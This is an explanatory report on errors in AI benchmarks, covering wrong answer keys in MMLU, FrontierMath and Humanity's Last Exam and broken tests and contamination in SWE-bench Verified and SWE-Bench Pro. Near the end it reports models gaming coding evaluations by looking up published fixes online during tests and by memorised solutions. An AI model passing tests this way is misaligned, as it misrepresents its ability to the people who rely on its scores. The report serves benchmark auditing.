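MMLU-Redux had already corrected the answer keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions. Unanimous opposition flagged 34 of these and missed the other 51, or 60%.

The rule misses so many errors because a single model that matches the wrong key, whether by luck, by having memorized it or by making the same mistake, is enough to hide the error. Adding more models would therefore make the rule miss more. If each model independently had a 93% chance of giving the correct answer to a question with a wrong key, all twelve would do so only 42% of the time, which is close to the 40% that the rule caught.

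A looser rule catches more wrong keys but flags more questions for people to read. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of models on statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. This found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

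The Stanford AI Lab looks for faulty questions by comparing right and wrong answers across many models. Its method makes the common assumption that a model's average score sums up its ability. Models with high averages should then generally do better on any sound question than models with low ones, so a question that breaks this pattern is flagged. A language model comments on the flagged questions before human experts decide. At best, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. Correcting one benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place (Stanford University, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* puts the share of "benchmarks" with serious flaws at 5%, although it seems to use the word for single questions.

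### Mistakes that models share

All these methods become less trustworthy if models make the same mistakes. Models learn from much of the same web text by similar methods, so their errors are far from independent. If the errors were independent, twelve models would almost never all choose the same wrong answer.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared the wrong answers of three models on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two models were both marked wrong, they had chosen the same option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their answers were matched at random. Some of this agreement must come from faulty keys, which mark both models wrong when both choose the right answer. But models can also agree when no facts determine the answer. In *Shared Imagination*, one model wrote questions about invented concepts, for example in physics,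 and other models could still pick the intended answer.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. It found 160 questions that every model got wrong, most of which had a correct key. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. The key is therefore suspect when nearly all models choose the same wrong answer, whereas a question that they all fail in different ways may just be difficult.

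Even this signal gets weaker as the questions get harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each medical question from a single model and looked at the questions where all eight agreed. Such agreement is much less informative than agreement among twelve models from three companies. The unanimous answers contradicted the key 13 to 22% of the time on three medical tests, and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, a test of specialist knowledge. It's hard to believe that so many of the keys are wrong, so most of these contradictions must be the model's own errors.

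*From Small to Large* (2026) comes closer to Yue and Vance's design, with twelve models from six providers and 3,076 medical questions. All twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight gave the same answer. A review of the 107 judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 (61%), but no independent clinicians checked these verdicts. Part of the gap between this figure and Yue and Vance's 91% comes from the looser rule for selecting questions. Part may also come from the questions themselves, because most of MMLU is easy for current models, which leaves fewer mistakes for them to have in common.

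Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they all received the same bad input. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search company filings for a particular kind of condition in loan agreements. About one in twenty of the filings that all four marked negative contained one. Gun traced 16 of these misses, and each came from a rule the models shared, such as which part of the filing to read. An MMLU question that lost a sentence in copying could have the same effect. The key would be right for the original question, but twelve competent models would agree on a different answer to the shortened one.

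Automatically replacing keys with the models' consensus would therefore be a mistake. In Yue and Vance's sample, this would have left two of the 63 items wrong and altered six keys that may be right. It would also favour future models that resemble the twelve models used. One possible safeguard is to show a model evidence against its answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, this made the model give up 14 to 27% of its wrong unanimous answers and only 3 to 6% of its correct ones. But most of the wrong answers remained, so somebody who knows the subject still has to read the question.

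### Platinum benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up fifteen older tests in early 2025 to find out which of the remaining failures were the models' own mistakes. They defined a "platinum" benchmark as one with so few faulty items that a perfect model could score 100%. They gave questions from each test to several leading models and read every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They then corrected wrong answers in the key and deleted bad questions.

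Vendrow and colleagues deleted 310 of the 3,062 questions in the fourteen text-only tests as bad questions and corrected the answer keys of 26. They deleted only 2 of the 270 questions in MMLU's high-school mathematics section, but 86 of 250 in one reading test. Another reading test includes questions deliberately made unanswerable by altering real ones, and some of these are nonsense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Vendrow and colleagues deleted 352 of the 600 questions in the fifteenth test, which asks about photographs.

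These counts are minimums, because the method overlooks any bad question on which every model matched the key. It still flags far more questions than a rule that requires every model to disagree with the key. Of the 51 wrong keys that Yue and Vance's rule missed, it would overlook only those that all twelve models matched. But it requires a lot of reading, which is manageable for school arithmetic and much less so for questions that only a specialist can check.

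On most of the tests, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, so researchers who had blamed the last few lost points on bad labels were largely right. But on most of the cleaned tests, no model scored 100%. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", and asks whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. The key correctly says the coffee, but models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all chose the pen. A rule that flags a key when every model disagrees with it would have wrongly flagged this one if it had used only those three models.

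Those results are for the models of January 2025, and such findings go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 newer models and found that 44% of the original effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Failures of basic ability, such as miscounting letters, were the most likely to have disappeared, so current models may no longer fail on the pen and coffee examples.

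Newer models still fail at some easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find simple, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. A model passed a group only if it answered all four variants correctly on four tries each, and the same five models passed 86% of the groups on average. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would pass only 61% of the groups, so the models must be failing repeatedly on particular groups. Most of the mistakes involve vision, and more than half of the counting errors among them are off by one.

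Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models fail at ordinary tasks. Technical faults in the testing explain only a small part of the result. When *Humanity's First Exam* counts every refusal, cut-off reply and software error as correct, only three pairs of neighbouring models swap places in its ranking of 18.

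## Errors in the expert-written questions of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam both turned out to have a higher share of faults than MMLU, even though specialists wrote their questions from scratch and other specialists reviewed them. Most of MMLU's known faults look like careless copying, which writing new questions should have avoided.

### How mathematicians wrote FrontierMath

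FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced it in *FrontierMath* as the work of more than 60 mathematicians. The original version grew to 350 problems. Tiers 1 to 3 had 300, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 had 50 at research level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

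Each FrontierMath answer is a single mathematical object that a program can check, often a very large whole number. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short function that returns its answer. It earns a point if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The writers chose answers that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing, but this also makes their own small mistakes serious. If a writer has the right idea but loses a minus sign in the last line, a competent solver will almost never match the answer key.

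Expert reviewers checked every FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then reviewed a random sample again and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, which Besiroglu and colleagues compared to the error rate in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2026, Epoch AI found an error rate of 42%, about eight times as high. Writers added some problems after the first estimate, so the two figures don't describe quite the same set, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If 42% of problems are faulty and reviewers spot every fault, even a sample of only 20 will contain at most one faulty problem about three times in 10,000.

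The second reviewers must therefore have missed most of the faults. They probably read the writer's solution instead of solving the problem themselves, since solving it can take days. Someone who follows a derivation line by line can easily accept a mistaken step.

### The audit of June 2026

A few errors came to light before the full audit. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI fixed in January 2026. One had an error in its grading program, and five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had in fact solved it. The other had an error in its statement, as did one of Epoch AI's public sample problems. Several models had answered the sample problem with 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed but not for the one its writer intended.

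When two models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, their agreement is much stronger evidence of an error in the key if the answer is a twelve-digit number than if the question is multiple-choice. Two models are very unlikely to reach the same wrong twelve-digit number unless they make the same mistake.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but had people review the whole dataset before changing any scores. The final error count, reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, was higher than the number of flags.

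| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI calls the errors "small but critical" in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A blog post by abvx, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, lists lost signs, answers that are off by one, and mistakes in turning correct solutions into checking code. It also credits GPT-5.5 with finding many of the errors. The post cites no sources for these claims, though errors of that sort would fit Epoch AI's description.

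### What the correction did to the scores

FrontierMath is a good test of the formula for a score on a faulty benchmark because nobody can guess its answers. The chance q of matching a faulty key should be close to zero, which reduces the formula to a(1 − e), where a is the model's true ability and e is the share of faulty problems. Dividing a model's old score by 1 − e should therefore give its true ability. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 before the benchmark was corrected. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that collects benchmark results, gives the model's scores on the corrected version.

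| | Old score | Prediction from the formula | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 87% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 38% | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35% | 56% | 73% |

The predictions for GPT-5.4 Pro are close, but GPT-5.5 did far better than predicted from its old score. The correction can't account for all of GPT-5.5's rise. Epoch AI ranks models on the problems it has not published, and Tier 4 had 48 of these before the audit and 41 after. GPT-5.5 went from 17 correct answers to 30. At most 12 of the 41 problems had changed, so even if it solved all 12 and kept its earlier 17, it would have reached only 29. It must therefore have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had failed before, and probably several. Models often give different answers on different tries, and with 41 problems the margin of error on a score of 73% is about 14 points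 either way.

Errors in the old version of FrontierMath made the models seem further from solving it than they were. About 43 of every 100 problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, and a model as good as GPT-5.4 Pro would fail only about 10 of the other 57. Faulty problems therefore accounted for roughly four fifths of its apparent failures. By October 2025, the models tested had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. This looked like the limit of what AI could do, but it was also almost exactly the noise ceiling, the share of problems that were not faulty.

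OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of it, which raises the question of contamination. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and 42% of those it doesn't. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The audit also provides evidence against memorisation. GPT-5.4 Pro gained 32 points on Tiers 1–3 when Epoch AI fixed the wrong answer keys, whereas a model that had memorised the solutions would have matched those keys and lost points when they were corrected.

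When the corrected version of FrontierMath came out in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on Tier 4. A model that good would have scored about 61% on the uncorrected problems, and people would probably still describe Tier 4 as a frontier.

A Chinese news report, henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), adds that Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. This also supports the corrected answer keys, because when a solver can't guess an answer and hasn't seen it, matching the key is close to an independent check that the key is right. The check is weaker for the Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI holds.

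Epoch AI has since built another benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, which has no answer keys. Its 68 problems are mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Computer checking makes grading errors very unlikely, but a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean would mean that a model proves the wrong statement. An AI translated 18 of the 68, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

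### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam because models had nearly mastered tests like MMLU. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors who competed for a prize pool of $500,000. As Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors submitted each question to several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed to answer it correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Experts with graduate degrees then reviewed these and suggested improvements, and the organisers chose the final set.

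The instructions for reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not require them to fully verify a contributor's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. In five minutes, a reviewer can judge whether a question is clear and looks difficult, but often not whether the answer is right.

FutureHouse, a research laboratory that builds AI tools for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. Its literature-searching program compared the answers with published research, and outside experts then judged a random sample of 150. They found that the evidence supported 51% of the answers and directly contradicted 29%, while 19% depended on assumptions or opinion. The 29% figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

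One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, which decay in about a millisecond. Theory also predicts that oganesson would be solid at room temperature and more reactive than the other elements in its group, so it's doubtful that it counts as a noble gas. A well-informed model could reasonably answer radon and be marked wrong.

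According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's makers partially replicated the findings and said they hoped to revise the questions continuously. Their own experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for all the public questions. Some of these answers may be correct, since the second expert may be wrong, but even the 15.4% rate is more than twice the fault rate of MMLU.

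A later project, *HLE-Verified* (2026), checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted about a quarter unchanged, revised most of the rest, and left 689 unresolved. Leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision. Scores rose much more when FrontierMath was corrected, partly because models were still failing many of the Humanity's Last Exam questions that had no errors.

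The makers have now issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half of which test reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced the full exam with this set in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, with a margin of about 3 points. On the original exam, the best models of early 2025 scored below 10%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the help of tools. If 15% of the original questions are faulty and the model never gives the wrong answer listed in the key, 74.2% corresponds to about 87% on the sound questions. The 68% and 74.2% scores can't be compared directly, because both the models and the questions differ.

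### What happens when only hard questions survive

FutureHouse blamed the errors in Humanity's Last Exam partly on the rule that a question was accepted only if the models failed to match its answer key. The rule excludes questions that every model can answer, which are useless for telling models apart. But it can also let through questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly will not match the key.

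Suppose that a share f of submitted questions have wrong keys, that all of these pass the filter, and that the models solve a share s of the sound questions. The share of faulty questions among those that pass is then

f / ( f + (1 − f)(1 − s) )

Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions (5%) have wrong answer keys. If the models solve 60% of the 950 sound questions, 380 sound questions survive alongside the 50 faulty ones, and 12% of the surviving set is faulty. If the models solve 90%, only 95 sound questions survive and the faulty share is 34%. If they solve 98%, it is 72%. The contributors are equally careful in all three cases, and the faulty share rises only because the models have improved.

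Only about 19% of the attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam passed the filter. If every question with a wrong answer key passed, an error rate of 3% among the attempts would produce a rate of 15% among the questions that remained. This estimate is rough, because many attempts were revisions of the same question and the reviewers must have caught some errors. But the revisions may have raised the error rate, because a contributor who kept rewording a question until the models failed could have made it either harder or faulty, and received the same message in both cases.

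The makers later added a filter that could have a similar effect. To keep the exam from becoming a test of web searching, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, used models with search tools to find questions whose answers were easy to look up online, then removed these and replaced some of them with reserve questions. This procedure can remove a question whose answer key agrees with the published literature, but it leaves in one whose key contradicts the literature, because a model that finds the right paper will be marked wrong. This may be one reason why FutureHouse found so many contradictions in chemistry and biology.

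Choosing questions that models fail lets in far fewer wrong answer keys if people can check the answers quickly. *Humanity's First Exam* also favours questions that a leading model gets wrong, but these are tasks such as counting the mugs in a photograph, where a reviewer can see at once whether the key is right. The five best models each matched 96 to 98% of the keys on a single try, which would be very unlikely if many of the keys were wrong.

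FrontierMath shows that a benchmark can have many faults without being filtered for questions that models fail, since Besiroglu and colleagues describe no such filter. But on any benchmark, as models get better, broken questions make up a growing share of those they still fail, so the unsolved questions are a sensible place to start an audit.

### Can rankings survive when scores do not?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, according to *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* in Quanta Magazine (2026). He has also studied why they drove progress anyway. A large part of his explanation is that researchers mainly needed to know which of two methods was better, and benchmarks worked well for that comparison even when the scores themselves meant little.

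The best evidence comes from ImageNet. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their order hardly changed. Salaudeen and Hardt went further with *ImageNot* (2024), which used quite different categories and noisy labels from the web. They trained the best-known model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

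The formula for measured scores also predicts that wrong answer keys lower scores without changing how models rank, as long as every model is equally likely to match the wrong answers. The exception is models whose scores are so close that random error decides their order.

FrontierMath comes close to the ideal case because hardly any model can match a faulty answer key. Epoch AI found that correcting the errors raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar. At least one pair of models did switch places on Tier 4, where GPT-5.4 Pro went from one problem ahead of GPT-5.5 to six behind. The original one-problem gap was too small to be meaningful, and a gap of six out of 41 is about the largest that chance could produce. The audit supports Hardt on the broad order of the models, but it gives no reason to trust the order of models with similar scores.

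Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions chosen because particular models had failed them, which puts those models at a disadvantage against newer or untested ones. Correcting the answer key doesn't remove this bias, because the bias also affects questions without errors. A ranking is safer if it includes only models released after the exam, although a new model may share some weaknesses with its predecessors from the same company.

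Even a perfect ranking of models is not enough for some decisions. A company might apply stricter safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on a test of hazardous biology. If 30% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that can answer 80% of the questions with correct keys will score about 56%, and the company will not apply the safeguards. Knowing that the model ranks first would not help, because the best model available could be harmless or dangerous. Such errors are also more worrying here than in a product comparison, because they make a model look less capable than it is.

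Benchmark errors also cause problems for forecasters. Someone who predicted in early 2026 that the best model would score 80% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 by the end of the year was right about the models, but that score was practically impossible on the original benchmark. Someone who extrapolated from past scores would have seen them level off as they approached 57% and might have concluded that progress in mathematics was slowing.

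## Broken tests and leaked solutions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so evaluators run tests on a model's code instead of comparing it with a list of correct answers. A faulty test can misgrade the code, just as a wrong answer key would. The best-known coding benchmarks are SWE-bench and its descendants, whose scores appear in most announcements of new coding models. OpenAI endorsed and then rejected two of them, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, in less than two years.

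### From a bug report to a score

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes from an issue, meaning a bug report or request, that the project's programmers later resolved. Their solution included a fix and some tests, and the benchmark uses both.

1. The benchmark's makers rewind the project's code to the moment before the fix.
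2. The model receives this code and the text of the issue, but not the tests. It edits the code, and its edits form a patch.
3. A grading program runs two groups of tests on the patched code. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they show whether the patch has broken something else.
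4. The model earns a point only if every test in both groups passes.

The project's programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, often after a long discussion that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy". The programmers decided to phase the setting out, and their test checks for a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

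OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to find such tasks. Three of them independently examined each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks and rated the issue text and the tests from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe). OpenAI discarded a task if any developer rated either one 2 or higher. The developers flagged vague issue texts in 38.3% of tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%, and the screening removed 68.3% of tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept 500 of these, including as many of the harder ones as it could, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

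GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the increase. But average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

### Why OpenAI retired Verified

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

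They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8% they were too broad and checked for features that the task never mentioned. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

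The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, the noise ceiling would be about 84%, and the best models were already scoring close to that. Auditing failures also reveals little about tests that are too easy to pass, since o3 would usually have passed them.

Surprisingly, 82 faulty tasks passed a screening in which any one of three developers could reject a task. Perhaps a faulty test often looks reasonable until someone writes a correct solution that fails it.

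### One faulty task

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows how this happens. Pylint's pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. The user gave the example of a variable "a" with a hint that it holds text, and wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

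Suppose a model writes a function called "read_hint" that reads the hints, and uses it to draw the diagram correctly. But the hidden test file begins by importing a function called "get_annotation", the name the human programmer chose. The model's code has no function with that name, so Python reports an error and never runs the tests in that file. The model gets no point, although the name "get_annotation" appears nowhere in the issue.

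A model can still pass this task if it guesses the name or remembers it from training. Narrow tests therefore increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model that has not seen the fix can work it out and pass a fair task, but it will probably fail the pylint task even if it works out the fix.

### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI first noticed the problem in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

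OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have given them away in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. All three questioned models reproduced details of at least some tasks.

The published examples are not equally convincing as evidence of memorisation. Gemini received only a task's identification number and produced details of the issue and the corrected line of code, which is hard to explain without memorisation. GPT-5.2 received a hint that described most of the fix, but it also supplied a password check that the hint had left out. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix was to delete those lines, so they were in the old code that any model is given when it attempts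 the task. This shows that Claude had memorised the file and the location of the change, but not that it had memorised a solution.

OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks gave strong evidence, or how many points memorisation added to scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects in Verified by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting the part near the bug. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The programs behaved as before and the same tests still applied, but the four models they tested lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points.

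To check whether the disguise itself made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks from issues that programmers had posted after the models' release. The models needed more steps on these, but their scores held up, so familiarity is the likelier explanation for the drop on Verified. Renaming lowered scores the most, so much of the advantage seems to come from knowing a project's vocabulary rather than the fix. Still, when experts revealed each issue to the models bit by bit, every model recalled details it had not yet received in more than 65% of the tasks, and part of the fix or tests in more than 18%.

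A solution can also leak through the task itself. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), researchers who read successful SWE-bench patches in 2024 found that for about a third of them, the issue or its comments already contained the solution.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025, as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes several defences against the faults of the older benchmarks. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of start-ups, and Scale AI holds back the other 858 to check later whether models have been tuned to the public ones. The public tasks come from projects with "copyleft" licences, which restrict how companies can reuse the code, so Deng and colleagues expected AI companies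 to keep it out of their training sets.

The tasks are also larger, with the human fix changing an average of 107 lines in four files. To prevent failures like the one in pylint, Scale AI's writers added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would call. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

They were not enough. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the project's code examined each task several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of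 the 731). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

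The audit again found tests that required unstated details of the original fix, and instructions that left out requirements or misled the model. It also found tests with low coverage, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%.

### A score above the noise ceiling

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The latter score is above the noise ceiling, which should be near 70% if 30% of the tasks are broken.

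Part of the rise comes from a change in test conditions. The 23.3% matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium effort with spending limited to $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit but 41.8% in their main results, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 43.6%. Measured from 43.6%, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57.

The later figure also depends on how the model was run. Wombatech, a site that compares published scores, attributes the 80.3% to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in software that Anthropic set up itself. In June the highest score in Scale AI's standard set-up was 59.1%, by a different model. Better conditions can explain a large rise, but not a score above the ceiling, because a correct patch still fails an unfair test no matter how much money is spent running the model.

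The ceiling is higher than 70%, though, because tests with low coverage make a task too easy and so don't hold scores down. Tests that may reject correct work affect between 23% and 25% of the benchmark, which puts the ceiling at about 75 to 77%. A model that solved 95% of the other tasks would score about 72%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a third of the tasks with unfair tests.

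This is possible because a model can sometimes pass an unfair test, for example by studying the rest of the project and guessing the right function name. Models had almost no chance of guessing correctly on FrontierMath, where scores stayed below the ceiling until Epoch AI corrected the problems. Some tasks may also not be broken. When Scale AI later audited the same benchmark, its automated checks flagged 200 tasks, and its engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of them.

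Models can also memorise the missing details. In February OpenAI found some contamination on Pro, though less often than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. In April, OpenAI noted beside the Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. A model that can't reproduce the complete fix may still pass an unfair test if it has memorised the name of one parameter.

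Better evidence supports a simpler explanation, that models looked up the answers during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, for the coding company Cursor) reports that one leading model retrieved the published fix in 63% of the tasks it passed. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, just below the revised ceiling, once Cursor closed off access. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied published fixes in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark.

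Those 237 passes also show that a model often copies a fix it could have written itself. The share of copied answers therefore overstates how much the score depends on copying. The drop in score after the evaluator closes off access is a better measure. If copying raised the 80.3% score by even half as much as it raised the scores in these two cases, it would account for most or all of the excess over the ceiling.

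### Repairing the benchmark

Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a repaired version of the public tasks in October 2026. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers judged every task that the final automated checks had flagged. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix had to solve the new version from the text alone. If the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task. The team also blocked internet access and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project.

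They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which leaves 642.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 247 | Too low |
| Tests check something the instructions never state | 141 | Too low, except for models that guess or remember it |
| Tests too weak | 34 | Too high |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Too high |
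| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Other | 21 | None or unclear |

The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But just over half of them had faults in the grading program or environment, and many of the repairs changed settings such as which tests the program runs. Excluding the tasks with these faults and those in the "other" row leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two audits may disagree about individual tasks.

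On the repaired version, Claude Opus 5 failed four of 642 tasks, a score of 99.4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 failed six. This is good evidence that the repairs worked, because a model could hardly score so high if many tests still rejected correct solutions. It also means that the benchmark was already saturated for the best models when it came out. Weaker models still differ, with scores as low as 87.2%, and on a subset of 51 hard tasks the same models scored between 52.9% and 98.0%. With only 51 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 90% is about 8 points.

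The repairs may also favour Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. One of the automated checks examined tasks that these models had failed and flagged those that seemed to be at fault. It added 39 tasks that the other final check had not flagged. A task that unfairly rejected only some other model's solution would have been less likely to be flagged. The effect is probably small, but only two tasks separate first and second place.

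Dan and colleagues also describe another repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, called SWE-Bench Pro Verified. Its developers revised 102 tasks, starting from faults that other people had reported. They checked their changes by running models on the tasks, whereas Dan and colleagues used engineers. After that team blocked access to the published fixes, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 of its failures became passes.

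Neither repair makes the benchmark a measure of good programming, because tests can show that a patch works but reveal little about whether other programmers could read or maintain it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which promotes a competing benchmark, cites experiments by the research organisation METR in which high-scoring models often wrote patches that a project's maintainers would not have accepted.

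### Newer tasks and private tasks

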